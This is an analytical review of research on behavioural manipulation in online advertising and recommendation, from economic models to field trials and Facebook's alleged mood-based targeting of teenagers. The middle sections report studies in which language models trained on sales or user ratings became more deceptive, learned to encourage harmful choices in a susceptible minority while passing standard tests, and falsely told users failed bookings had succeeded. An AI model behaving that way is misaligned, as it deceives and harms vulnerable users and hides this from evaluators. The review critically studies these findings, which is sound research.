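*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user can learn which it is only by using it. Only bad products disappoint, and they normally do so sooner or later, at which point the user stops paying. But some bad products are "glossy". Attractive packaging, hidden costs or exaggerated benefits conceal their defects for a while, and they can't disappoint the user until this gloss wears off.

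As long as nothing goes wrong, the user becomes more confident that the product is good. The platform charges whatever the user expects the product to be worth, so the price rises with the user's confidence.

At first the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers the product that the user rates highest, keeps offering it until it disappoints, and then moves to the next. Once it has enough data on similar customers, the platform can tell which products started out glossy. The full derivation is in an earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), and a small example shows what the knowledge is worth. Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user gives any new product a 50% chance of being good and will pay 0.50 for it. The platform knows that a glossy product is certainly bad. It also knows that a product without gloss has a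 better chance than the user thinks:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) = 67%

If the platform offers a product without gloss, the user pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average and gains 0.17. If it offers a glossy one, the user pays the same price for something worth nothing and loses 0.50.

The platform's data raise its profit whether the gloss lasts for days or years, but the effect on the user differs. If the gloss wears off within days, a glossy product makes money only briefly before the user is disappointed. The platform earns more by steering the user away from it, so the data help the user. If the gloss lasts for years, the platform earns more from the glossy product, because the user learns nothing bad about it and its price keeps rising. A product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and the user could discover that at any time. The platform therefore steers the user towards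 the glossy product, and the user ends up worse off than before the platform had the data.

Having more products to choose from can make this worse. If a platform has only a few, the user may already doubt the glossy ones and not pay much for them. Adding products makes it more likely that the user trusts a glossy one about as much as the best alternative. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the result for cases where the gloss is long-lasting, the user starts with similar expectations of every product, and the platform already has enough products.

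The model depends on users not realising that an offer reveals something about what the platform knows. A fully rational user could treat any offer other than their top-rated product as a warning, and the platform's knowledge would then be useless to it. Real people are between unsuspecting and fully rational, since most distrust advertising in general but can't tell which particular offer to distrust. The model also has only one platform, and the paper presenting it doesn't test it on data. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, published by the Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi suggests that competition could make the problem worse, because each platform a person joins could exploit the same data.

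Gloss differs from impulse. Someone could deliberate for a week over a glossy product and still be fooled, because they lack information, not time. The two overlap when the benefit is immediate and the cost is delayed, as with some of the credit cards and subscription programmes that Acemoglu and colleagues mention. For those products, an auditor applying the model can check how long buyers take to find out that they have made a mistake.

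### Whom it pays to persuade

The glossiness model assumes that advertising misleads people about quality. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) leave open how advertising works and ask whom a seller would show it to if the seller could choose precisely. In their model, an advertisement raises how much a person is willing to pay, and larger increases cost the seller more. There is a single seller, who charges everyone the same price.

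The seller gains nothing by advertising to people who would buy anyway. It also gains nothing by raising someone's willingness to pay if it stays below the price, and it wastes money by raising it above the price. So the seller starts with people who value the product at just under the price and raises their willingness to pay to exactly the price. It then moves on to people who value the product less, stopping when persuading the next person would cost more than the sale brings in.

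In the paper's example, people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without advertising, the seller's best price is 0.50. The price rises to about 0.57 if the seller has to advertise equally to everyone, and to about 0.82 with precise targeting. The example's cost formula implies that the targeting seller advertises to everyone who values the product between roughly 0.18 and 0.82. A person who valued it at 0.60 now pays 0.82 and, by their own original valuation, loses 0.22. A person who valued it at 0.90 sees no advertisement but also loses, because their gain from buying falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

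So targeted persuasion can harm people who never see it, and an audit of the recipients alone would miss that harm. The recipients themselves count as harmed only if their original valuation is treated as the true one. Dai and Koh also work through the opposite view, in which the advertisement makes the product worth more to the person, so nobody who buys loses by buying. Choosing between the two views requires the evidence of considered preference that is part of the four-part test. The harm isn't inevitable, because the same tools could lower the price to about 0.27 if used by someone trying to help consumers, although some of the people persuaded would still lose.

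The people in the target group are close to indifferent about buying, which is not the same as being impulsive. But if impulsive people are easier to persuade, it would be worthwhile for a seller to target those among them who are less inclined to buy. Current systems only partly fit Dai and Koh's model. Ranking by predicted response gives high scores to people who would buy anyway, whom the seller in the model ignores, so the model fits better the more a platform optimises for sales caused by its advertisements. The model also assumes perfect targeting and a seller with no competitors, both of which make persuasion more profitable than it would usually be.

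### Commercial reasons for restraint

A platform that disappoints its users may lose their attention. The best evidence of this comes from Google's experiments on how search advertising changes people's willingness to click (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*).

An ordinary week-long test might find that showing one group more advertisements raises revenue, but it would miss any slow change in users' habits. The Google team typically ran its tests for about three months and then gave both groups the same treatment. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had experienced before. The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that people learned to ignore advertisements or pay attention to them depending on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. Quality meant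 the relevance of the advertisement and the standard of the page it led to.

In response to the results, Google changed its auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an advertisement, with more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* draws on three natural experiments covering 10 million people and finds that users avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive advertisements on its front page.

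These findings are a serious objection to the idea that advertising systems simply maximise the next click. But they concern advertisements that were irrelevant or annoying, or that led to disappointing pages. An advertisement that works through impulse can be relevant and lead to an excellent page. A buyer who regrets the purchase only when the card bill arrives a month later may blame themselves or the shop and keep clicking on advertisements. Google also measured the change across whole groups of users, so the average could hide harm to a small impulsive minority. Its users were also searching for something, which people scrolling through a feed usually are not.

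Refunds give the seller a more direct reason for restraint, since each one costs it a sale. But they correct the ranking only if they fall within the attribution window, the period in which the system counts events. In the hourly Taobao figures, Luo and colleagues counted purchases made within three days of a click, and refunds within six. Most refunds came quickly, but some can come weeks after the purchase, and the system would count a gadget sent back on the tenth day as kept. Other companies may use different windows, so an auditor has to ask. Some purchases can't be returned, such as a takeaway meal or a lost bet. Their return rate would be zero, so a system that switched to ranking on kept sales would move them up relative to products that people return.

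Sellers who depend on repeat custom have another reason not to disappoint people. This reason is weak for one-off purchases such as a mattress or an online course, because the seller doesn't expect the customer to buy again. The platform expects the customer to come back, but it can replace a seller the customer no longer trusts. Makhdoumi describes the same pattern in the glossiness model, where the platform switches to another product once the customer learns that the first was poor.

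Repeat custom can also be a misleading sign of satisfaction. People return to a running shop because they like it, but people who are trying to stop gambling also return to betting sites. Both histories contain regular payments and no refunds, and both would tend to raise the estimated action rate for the next advertisement.

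## Comparing what people click with what they endorse

Payment records can't show whether a customer is a contented runner or a gambler who is trying to stop, but a researcher can ask the customer. A study of Twitter compared people's answers with the posts that a behaviour-based ranking chose for them. The posts were unpaid, so applying the findings to advertisements requires further argument.

### Twitter's two timelines

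In early 2023, Twitter (now X) offered its users two timelines. One listed tweets from the accounts a person followed, newest first. In the other, a recommender system ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each of their timelines. The users saw these tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

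The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects a user's deliberate choice of whom to follow. A feed may be full of angry posts just because its owner follows angry people. Comparing the two timelines separates the effect of that choice from the effect of the ranking.

Users rated the engagement timeline higher than the date-ordered one, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). The possible answers were "no" (−1), "indifferent" (0) and "yes" (+1), so the standard deviation can't be more than 1, and the advantage is equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving up one step. For political tweets, users rated the engagement timeline 0.18 standard deviations lower than the date-ordered one. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

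The political tweets that the ranking favoured expressed far more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (by 0.37). Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness, but also fewer tweets from the other political side, and it was about as hostile to that side as before. People can evidently endorse content that is bad for public debate, but the four-part test uses people's own aims as its standard, so this isn't a reason to reject their answers here.

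A better reason for doubt is that people can answer "yes" or "no" to twenty tweets in a row with little reflection. Their answers are closer to considered preferences than clicks are, but people may tire or give the answers that flatter them. The participants were also younger than Twitter's users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study is reasonable evidence that what people engage with differs from what they endorse, at least for political posts. It is weaker evidence that they act on impulse, because someone can write a careful reply to an infuriating tweet and still wish they had never seen it.

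### Setting tomorrow's limit today

A choice made a day ahead is stronger evidence. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; journal version 2022) reports a 2020 experiment that collected such choices. It recruited about 2,000 American adults, and an app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person couldn't immediately override it.

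Nobody paid this group to set limits, yet 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. That is hard to explain unless they expected to want something different later, as in the present-bias model.

In a second treatment, designed to measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Using the apps less for a while evidently makes it easier to keep using them less.

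Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. The 22 minutes that the limits removed are a conservative estimate of the effect of self-control problems. Each lapse also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. When the model includes this, the estimate rises to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. The higher estimate depends on assumptions, such as how fast a habit fades, as well as on the experiment.

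Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 4%. So naivety may be a smaller problem for screen time than the earlier discussion of naive buyers suggested, though people who volunteer for such a study may know their own habits unusually well.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song returned to the data in a policy paper, *Digital addiction* (2026). They report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a service and still be much better off with it. The effects on well-being are also small. In a 2025 experiment they cite, staying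 off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved an index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations.

The data are from the first year of the pandemic, before short videos became dominant in many feeds. Allcott and colleagues also guided participants through setting limits, and they expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. More importantly for the four-part test, the experiment never changed what the feeds showed, so although it provides good evidence of divergence and of a modest loss, it can't show that any recommender system selected for either.

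### From posts to advertisements

Milli and colleagues did not collect promoted tweets, so their result applies to advertisements only by analogy. The analogy is better for clicks than for purchases, because people have more reason to stop and think before buying.

Advertisers also have a financial reason, which social media feeds lack, not to pursue clicks alone. An infuriating post that attracts hundreds of replies is a success for an engagement ranking, but an infuriating advertisement that attracts clicks and no sales wastes money, so a competent advertiser will lower the bid or withdraw the advertisement. This protects people from pointless clicks, but not from purchases they later regret.

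The survey question would have to change too. Many people would rather see no advertisements at all, so asking whether they want more like this one reveals little. A researcher could instead take the advertisements a person was shown and a random sample of others they were eligible to see, give the full price of each product, and ask whether the person would want to have bought it by the following week. If the advertisements that were shown attracted many more clicks, but people were no more likely to want to have bought the products, that would be evidence that clicks and endorsement diverge in advertising itself.

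Feeds also affect how much advertising people see, because they influence how long people stay on them. If advertisements were spread evenly over the screen time in the 2020 experiment, nearly a third would appear during time that people would not have chosen in advance to spend on screen. People may also buy more impulsively during that time, but the experiment did not measure purchases.

### Training a model to write for clicks

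Ad ranking can only choose among the texts that advertisers supply, so a natural next step is to generate texts that will rank well. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces the idea of training a text generator on predicted clicks back to 2019. Meta has since tried it on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. If a bookshop types a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, the model offers several rewrites, and the shop chooses up to five versions to run.

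AdLlama's training began with old advertisements for which people had written several texts. The engineers paired texts from the same advertisement, so the picture, title and targeting were identical and only the wording differed. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions. In each of about 7 million pairs, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the wording, but this may overstate the wording's effect. Although the two texts had identical targeting, the tool that supplied these data looked for the version that worked best, so the texts could have reached somewhat different people.

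The engineers next trained a reward model, which gives each text a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that the first text will get the higher click-through rate:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

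Finally, the language model practised writing texts that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For an original text x and a rewrite y, the training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model. KL measures how much the new model's choice of words (π) differs from the reference model's (π_ref). The third is a penalty for length, which the engineers added because the texts kept getting longer. β and α set the weight of each penalty.

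This formula does not measure whether a text is true or what happens after the click. The penalty for drifting from the reference model may preserve some of that model's honesty, but only indirectly. When training went on too long, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising, so the engineers used a second reward model and a small round of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model.

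### The ten-week trial

Meta tested AdLlama from February to April 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 variations of their advertisements. Roughly half the advertisers, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the rest got an earlier model trained to imitate good examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand impressions. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

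The trial compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, so some of the gain may have come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from rather than from more attractive wording.

Jiang and colleagues state that clicks stand in for purchases, which are the real goal but too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose 5% of people who click go on to buy. Over 100,000 impressions, the old model would bring 3,100 clicks and 155 sales, and AdLlama would bring 3,300 clicks and 165 sales. But if the extra 200 clicks came from curious people who bought nothing, sales would stay at 155. We can't determine from the trial which of these happened, because the outcomes in the paper and its supplement are clicks, impressions, the number of advertisements and the number of variations. They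 don't include purchases, returns, regret or deceptive claims.

The AdLlama trial is therefore good evidence that a platform can get more clicks by selecting wording that people respond to. It does not show whether the wording works through impulse. A rewrite might get an extra click by stating a discount more clearly or by hinting that the discount ends tonight, and the reward model would score both as improvements. AdLlama also writes for an advertisement's whole audience, so the trial did not test text matched to one person's personality or mood.

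Meta could learn much more from the same trial. Because Meta assigned advertisers to groups at random, it could check a sample of each group's ad texts against the pages they link to. It could also track which clicks led to sales and refunds, where shops report them.

### When false claims sell

Some evidence already suggests what such a check might find. Murakami and colleagues report that a team that trained an advertising model with reinforcement learning in 2021 added a reward term to discourage attractive but unsupported phrases such as "free shipping". Without that term, the share of texts making unsupported claims rose significantly.

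In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the problem in a simulated shop. They told two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches that stayed true to the descriptions of real electronics products. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether pitches for 1,024 new products were deceptive or unfair.

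| Model and training | Wins against untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

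The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different rows of the table. When Llama was trained on winning pitches alone, sales rose by 6.3% and misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise, about three more misleading pitches per thousand, occurred when Llama was also trained on comments.

That rise is also small enough to be noise. In three rounds of judging, GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the pitches from before training and 28, 26 and 26 of those from after. The number of misleading pitches from Qwen rose more steeply, but sales barely increased, which fits poorly with the idea that the model was learning to deceive because deception increases sales.

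El and Zou found stronger evidence when they repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they live in a city. In that version, Llama trained with comments won 57.1% of the time, and GPT-4o flagged 33, 36 and 41 pitches, up from 22, 24 and 29. Across both kinds of customer, misleading pitches rose in all eight comparisons. So training for sales probably raises deception somewhat even when the instructions forbid it, but the size of the increase varies a lot and the starting rate is low.

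Deception, like the gloss in the earlier model, deprives a buyer of information rather than time. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about exploitation, showing that a reward for sales can favour methods nobody asked for. Training could teach a model to pressure or tempt buyers in the same way, but the experiment did not use GPT-4o to check specifically for either.

### Learning whom to manipulate

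*Moloch's Bargain* treats the audience as a single group. Exploitation becomes more worrying if a system learns to treat susceptible people differently, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings of the chatbots' answers. In one set of conversations, the user described a temptation such as gambling, overspending or making impulsive decisions. Most users gave high ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

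Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for tickets, and the chatbot called the plan clever.

The chatbot could usually see a short profile of the user, and the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or over-dependent. Because these descriptions could have made the task too easy, the researchers also tested other cues. In one test, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users from the descriptions of their character. In another test, the starting information was identical for both groups, and the chatbot had to work out who was susceptible from the conversation.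 It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

The colour test clearly shows selection through a proxy, since a preference for red does not suggest weakness. An advertising model has far more data about each person than these chatbots had, so it would probably find such a group more easily.

Standard tests missed most of this harmful behaviour. A chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. An audit that measures only how an advertising system affects the average user could fail in the same way.

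The remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in one. A booking assistant had learned to tell users falsely that failed bookings had gone through, and with the filter in place it learned to talk them out of booking instead. A filter for false claims in advertisements might similarly lead a model to pressure people without saying anything false.

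### How far to trust simulated customers

Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common susceptible people are. They reply that a tiny minority is enough for the result to matter. That is a fair answer about whether targeting can happen, but the simulation also made harmful encouragement the best way to earn a high rating from susceptible users. In a real shop, a lower price might be the most effective way to sell to the same people.

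The simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* are even odder, since GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played them from written personas that include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that an AI customer may also favour writing that resembles its own. If so, some of the sales gain comes only from style.

Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The p-value calculation treats the answers as independent, but each person gave about two dozen, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Participants also only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy; they didn't pay for the watch case or find out that it wasn't silicone.

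Simulated customers never discover this either, and they spend no real money, so they have no purchases to regret. Real customers can check a claim, leave a bad review or stop trusting the shop, and a model trained on their behaviour over several months might learn to avoid false claims. Simulations can therefore show what a training objective can produce, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

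Experiments on real people also have limits, because no researcher should train a model to tempt gamblers just to see whether it works. A platform could run a safer version with ordinary products by training one model on clicks and another on purchases that buyers say they are glad of a month later, then comparing the ads the two models write.

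## Testing claims about personality, mood and moment

The simulated chatbots learned by trial and error which users would give in to temptation. An advertiser could more directly infer someone's personality or mood from their data and choose wording to suit it, which marketing researchers call psychological targeting. Higher sales wouldn't make this exploitation, since a shop can offer a shy customer a quieter slogan without harming them. But if matching wording to ordinary traits works, matching it to weaknesses might work too.

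### Three campaigns on Facebook

The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports on three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, but it did let them select people by the pages they had "liked". The researchers used myPersonality, a database of millions of users' likes and their scores on a 100-question personality test, to find the likes most typical of people at each end of a trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

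The first campaign sold a British retailer's beauty products to women. Some advertisements were meant for introverts and some for extraverts, and each audience saw both kinds. The second promoted a crossword app in the same way, using openness to experience, which is a preference for novelty over convention. The published counts give these purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached:

| Product | Audience | Matching advertisement | Other advertisement |
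|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Introverts | 16 | 8 |
| Beauty products | Extraverts | 14 | 11 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app | High openness | 478 | 537 |

Across the two beauty audiences, matching raised the purchase rate by 54%, from about 10 to 15 per 100,000. For the crossword app, it raised installations by 31%, but the whole gain came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the matching advertisement, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

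The third campaign promoted a shooting game to players of similar games, whose likes suggested that they were introverted. A message offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day brought 15% more installations per person reached than the company's usual message, "Ready? FIRE!". The campaign had only one audience, so the new message may have worked better for everybody, although Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

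None of these campaigns tested whether advertising can exploit a weakness. The researchers chose consumer products because they were relatively uncontroversial, and warned that someone could use the same method to aim casino advertisements at people prone to problem gambling. They measured only clicks and purchases, not what people would prefer after reflection.

The beauty result is also odd because matching had no effect on clicks, only on what people did after clicking. Perhaps the matching wording gave visitors a better idea of what they would find in the shop, or perhaps Facebook had shown the matching advertisements to women who were more likely to buy anyway.

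### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised this second possibility in a 2018 critique. Matz and colleagues had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined who within each audience saw each advertisement, and this selection was not random.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how much this can distort a comparison. When a platform shows two advertisements to different mixes of people, even during a test, they call the pattern "divergent delivery". Suppose that 3% of keen shoppers and 1% of casual shoppers buy a product, whichever of two advertisements they see. The platform shows each advertisement to 1,000 people:

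| | Keen shoppers | Casual shoppers | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 700 | 300 | 21 + 3 = 24 |
| Advertisement B | 300 | 700 | 9 + 7 = 16 |

A and B are equally good, but A appears to sell 50% more only because different people saw them. That difference is close to the reported effect of matching in the beauty campaign.

The better advertisement can even look worse. In one of Braun and Schwartz's examples, advertisement A has an effect of 12 on one type of user and 31 on another, while B has effects of 8 and 29, so A is better for both. But the more responsive type makes up 42% of the people who see A and 74% of those who see B, so the average effect is about 20 for A and 24 for B. The advertiser sees only these averages and wrongly picks B.

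Braun and Schwartz encountered this problem in their own 2018 test of Facebook recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the advertisements for a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of those who saw the advertisements for patrol officers, although both targeted the same audience. An experimenter can correct for gender because Facebook reports it, but the system also uses many characteristics that Facebook doesn't report.

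Gordon later worked with researchers at Meta to measure how common the problem is. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the people who saw each version in 181,890 tests. It used 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's ranking models use to summarise a person. About 22% of the differences between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 holdout tests.

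A holdout test can therefore show whether a campaign works for the people it reaches, but not whether one wording is better than another. Running a separate holdout test for each wording doesn't solve this, because the wordings may still reach different people. Burtch and colleagues found no measurable imbalance when both versions had the same goal, targeting, budget, bidding and placement, but only three tests in their main sample met those conditions. Researchers have continued to describe ordinary platform tests as if they isolated the effect of the wording. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) try to correct this in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*.

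Facebook's optimisation could explain the 2017 results, but only if the system did more than in my two-advertisement example. If it showed one advertisement to keener shoppers everywhere, that advertisement would look better in both audiences. To produce the same pattern as matching, it would have to show the introverted advertisement to keener buyers among introverts, and the extraverted one to keener buyers among extraverts. This is possible because the system predicts each person's response to each advertisement separately. The original team replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their findings.

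In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other. An even random split would not produce such a large gap, though differences in budgets or prices might. Matching probably had some effect in these campaigns, but the size of the reported gains is unreliable.

Divergent delivery is itself evidence on the selection condition of the four-part test, though, because it shows that Meta's system routinely finds different people for different advertisements. Burtch and colleagues' data don't reveal whether the system finds insecure people for wording that sells well to them, because we can't tell from an imbalance in a summary number whether the people were insecure or differed in some other way.

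### Personalisation and better writing

In 2017, somebody had to write a separate advertisement for each personality. Language models can now do this at little cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports an experiment with iPhone advertisements that AI wrote for different personalities. Among people who read the advertisement for extraverts, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more, though nobody had to buy the phone. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could be chance. Because the experiment compared different readers of the same advertisement, it doesn't show that an extravert would pay more after reading the matched version than after reading a well-written general one.

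That comparison matters because an AI model can improve an advertisement without knowing anything about the reader. AdLlama's extra clicks, for instance, came from wording meant for a whole audience. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies of AI persuasion use generic messages. Few of them can therefore separate the gain from personalisation from the gain from better wording.

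Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, did separate them, using donations to charity. Each participant read six short appeals and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 had written half the appeals and people the other half. Some appeals suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a quite different person. The table shows the average share of the bonus that an appeal received:

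| Comparison | First experiment (658 people) | Second experiment (642 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written or human-written | 14.2% or 12.7% | 13.3% or 10.5% |
| Personalised or generic | No significant difference | 13.7% or 11.1% |

AI writing raised donations in both experiments, but personalisation raised them in only one. The model was also no better than the human writers at using personal details to increase donations. The largest of these differences is less than a third of a cent. The human writers were behavioural science students and members of the public, so professional copywriters might have done better. Giving to a cancer charity is also a poor stand-in for impulse buying. But the donations were real money, and the design shows that an advertiser who replaces generic human text with personalised AI text can't attribute the whole gain to personalisation.

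Evidence from a real retailer is more favourable to personalisation. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products to groups and sent them advertisements directly over WhatsApp, so an auction did not choose the audience. One group received a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted each customer by name and mentioned a product that suited their purchase history. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), this group's click-through rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of customers sent a generic video, and 9.4 points higher than that of customers sent a personalised image.

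These are large gains, but the generic video must have beaten the personalised image by about 3 points, so the format mattered too. Each customer received only one advertisement, and the novelty of being greeted by a digital ambassador may wear off. The retailer's staff controlled the wording and used AI only to produce the videos. They personalised the advertisements using purchase history rather than psychology. Suggesting cleaning sheets to someone who has bought the same brand's dishwashing liquid is much like the contact lens reminder, and need not exploit any weakness.

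*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a personality trait can be a weak point. The researchers showed 400 people phone advertisements written for readers high in openness or high in neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed. When GPT-3.5 wrote for openness, people with that trait reported a stronger intention to buy than others did (4.14 against 3.69 out of 5). When it wrote for neuroticism, anxious readers reported a weaker intention than others did (3.77 against 4.15). This second difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that anxious people are easy targets for advertisements written to suit their anxiety. The researchers suggest that such people may become more cautious.

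GPT-3.5 was already an old model, and the researchers gave it only a one-sentence instruction. A newer system that had learned from millions of sales might find wording that does work on anxious people. It would probably find it by testing many versions, as AdLlama's training did, rather than by following a psychologist's description of the trait.

In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personalisation and used newer models, including GPT-5. Each of 800 people chose between an AI-made and a human-made advertisement, and overall 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. The advantage was largest for advertisements that appealed to expert authority (63.0%) and popularity (62.5%), and it almost disappeared for those that stressed limited time or stock (51.5%). These last advertisements are the most obviously aimed at impulse, and some participants said they distrusted them. Both advertisements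 in that pair used urgency, so the result doesn't show whether urgency sells. There was only one pair for each type of appeal, so a single good picture could account for much of a result.

Better writing also improves advertisements' performance in the field. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes experiments in which advertisements refined by AI clustered among the best performers. The experiments measured engagement, so their results, like AdLlama's, do not show whether people went on to buy.

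### Reading a teenager's mood

Personality changes slowly, so someone who buys shoes on impulse at midnight has the same personality at noon. In judging whether advertising exploits impulses, it matters more whether a system can recognise when a person is likely to give in and act on it at that moment. The most serious allegation of this kind concerns teenagers on Facebook.

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported that a leaked document by Facebook staff in Australia described how the company could tell from young people's posts, pictures and activity when they felt "worthless" or needed a boost in confidence. Facebook acknowledged that it had done the research and shared it with an advertiser, but said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements.

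Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, disputed this account before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless or helpless and passed this information to advertisers. If a girl deleted a selfie, she said, advertisers could take that as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

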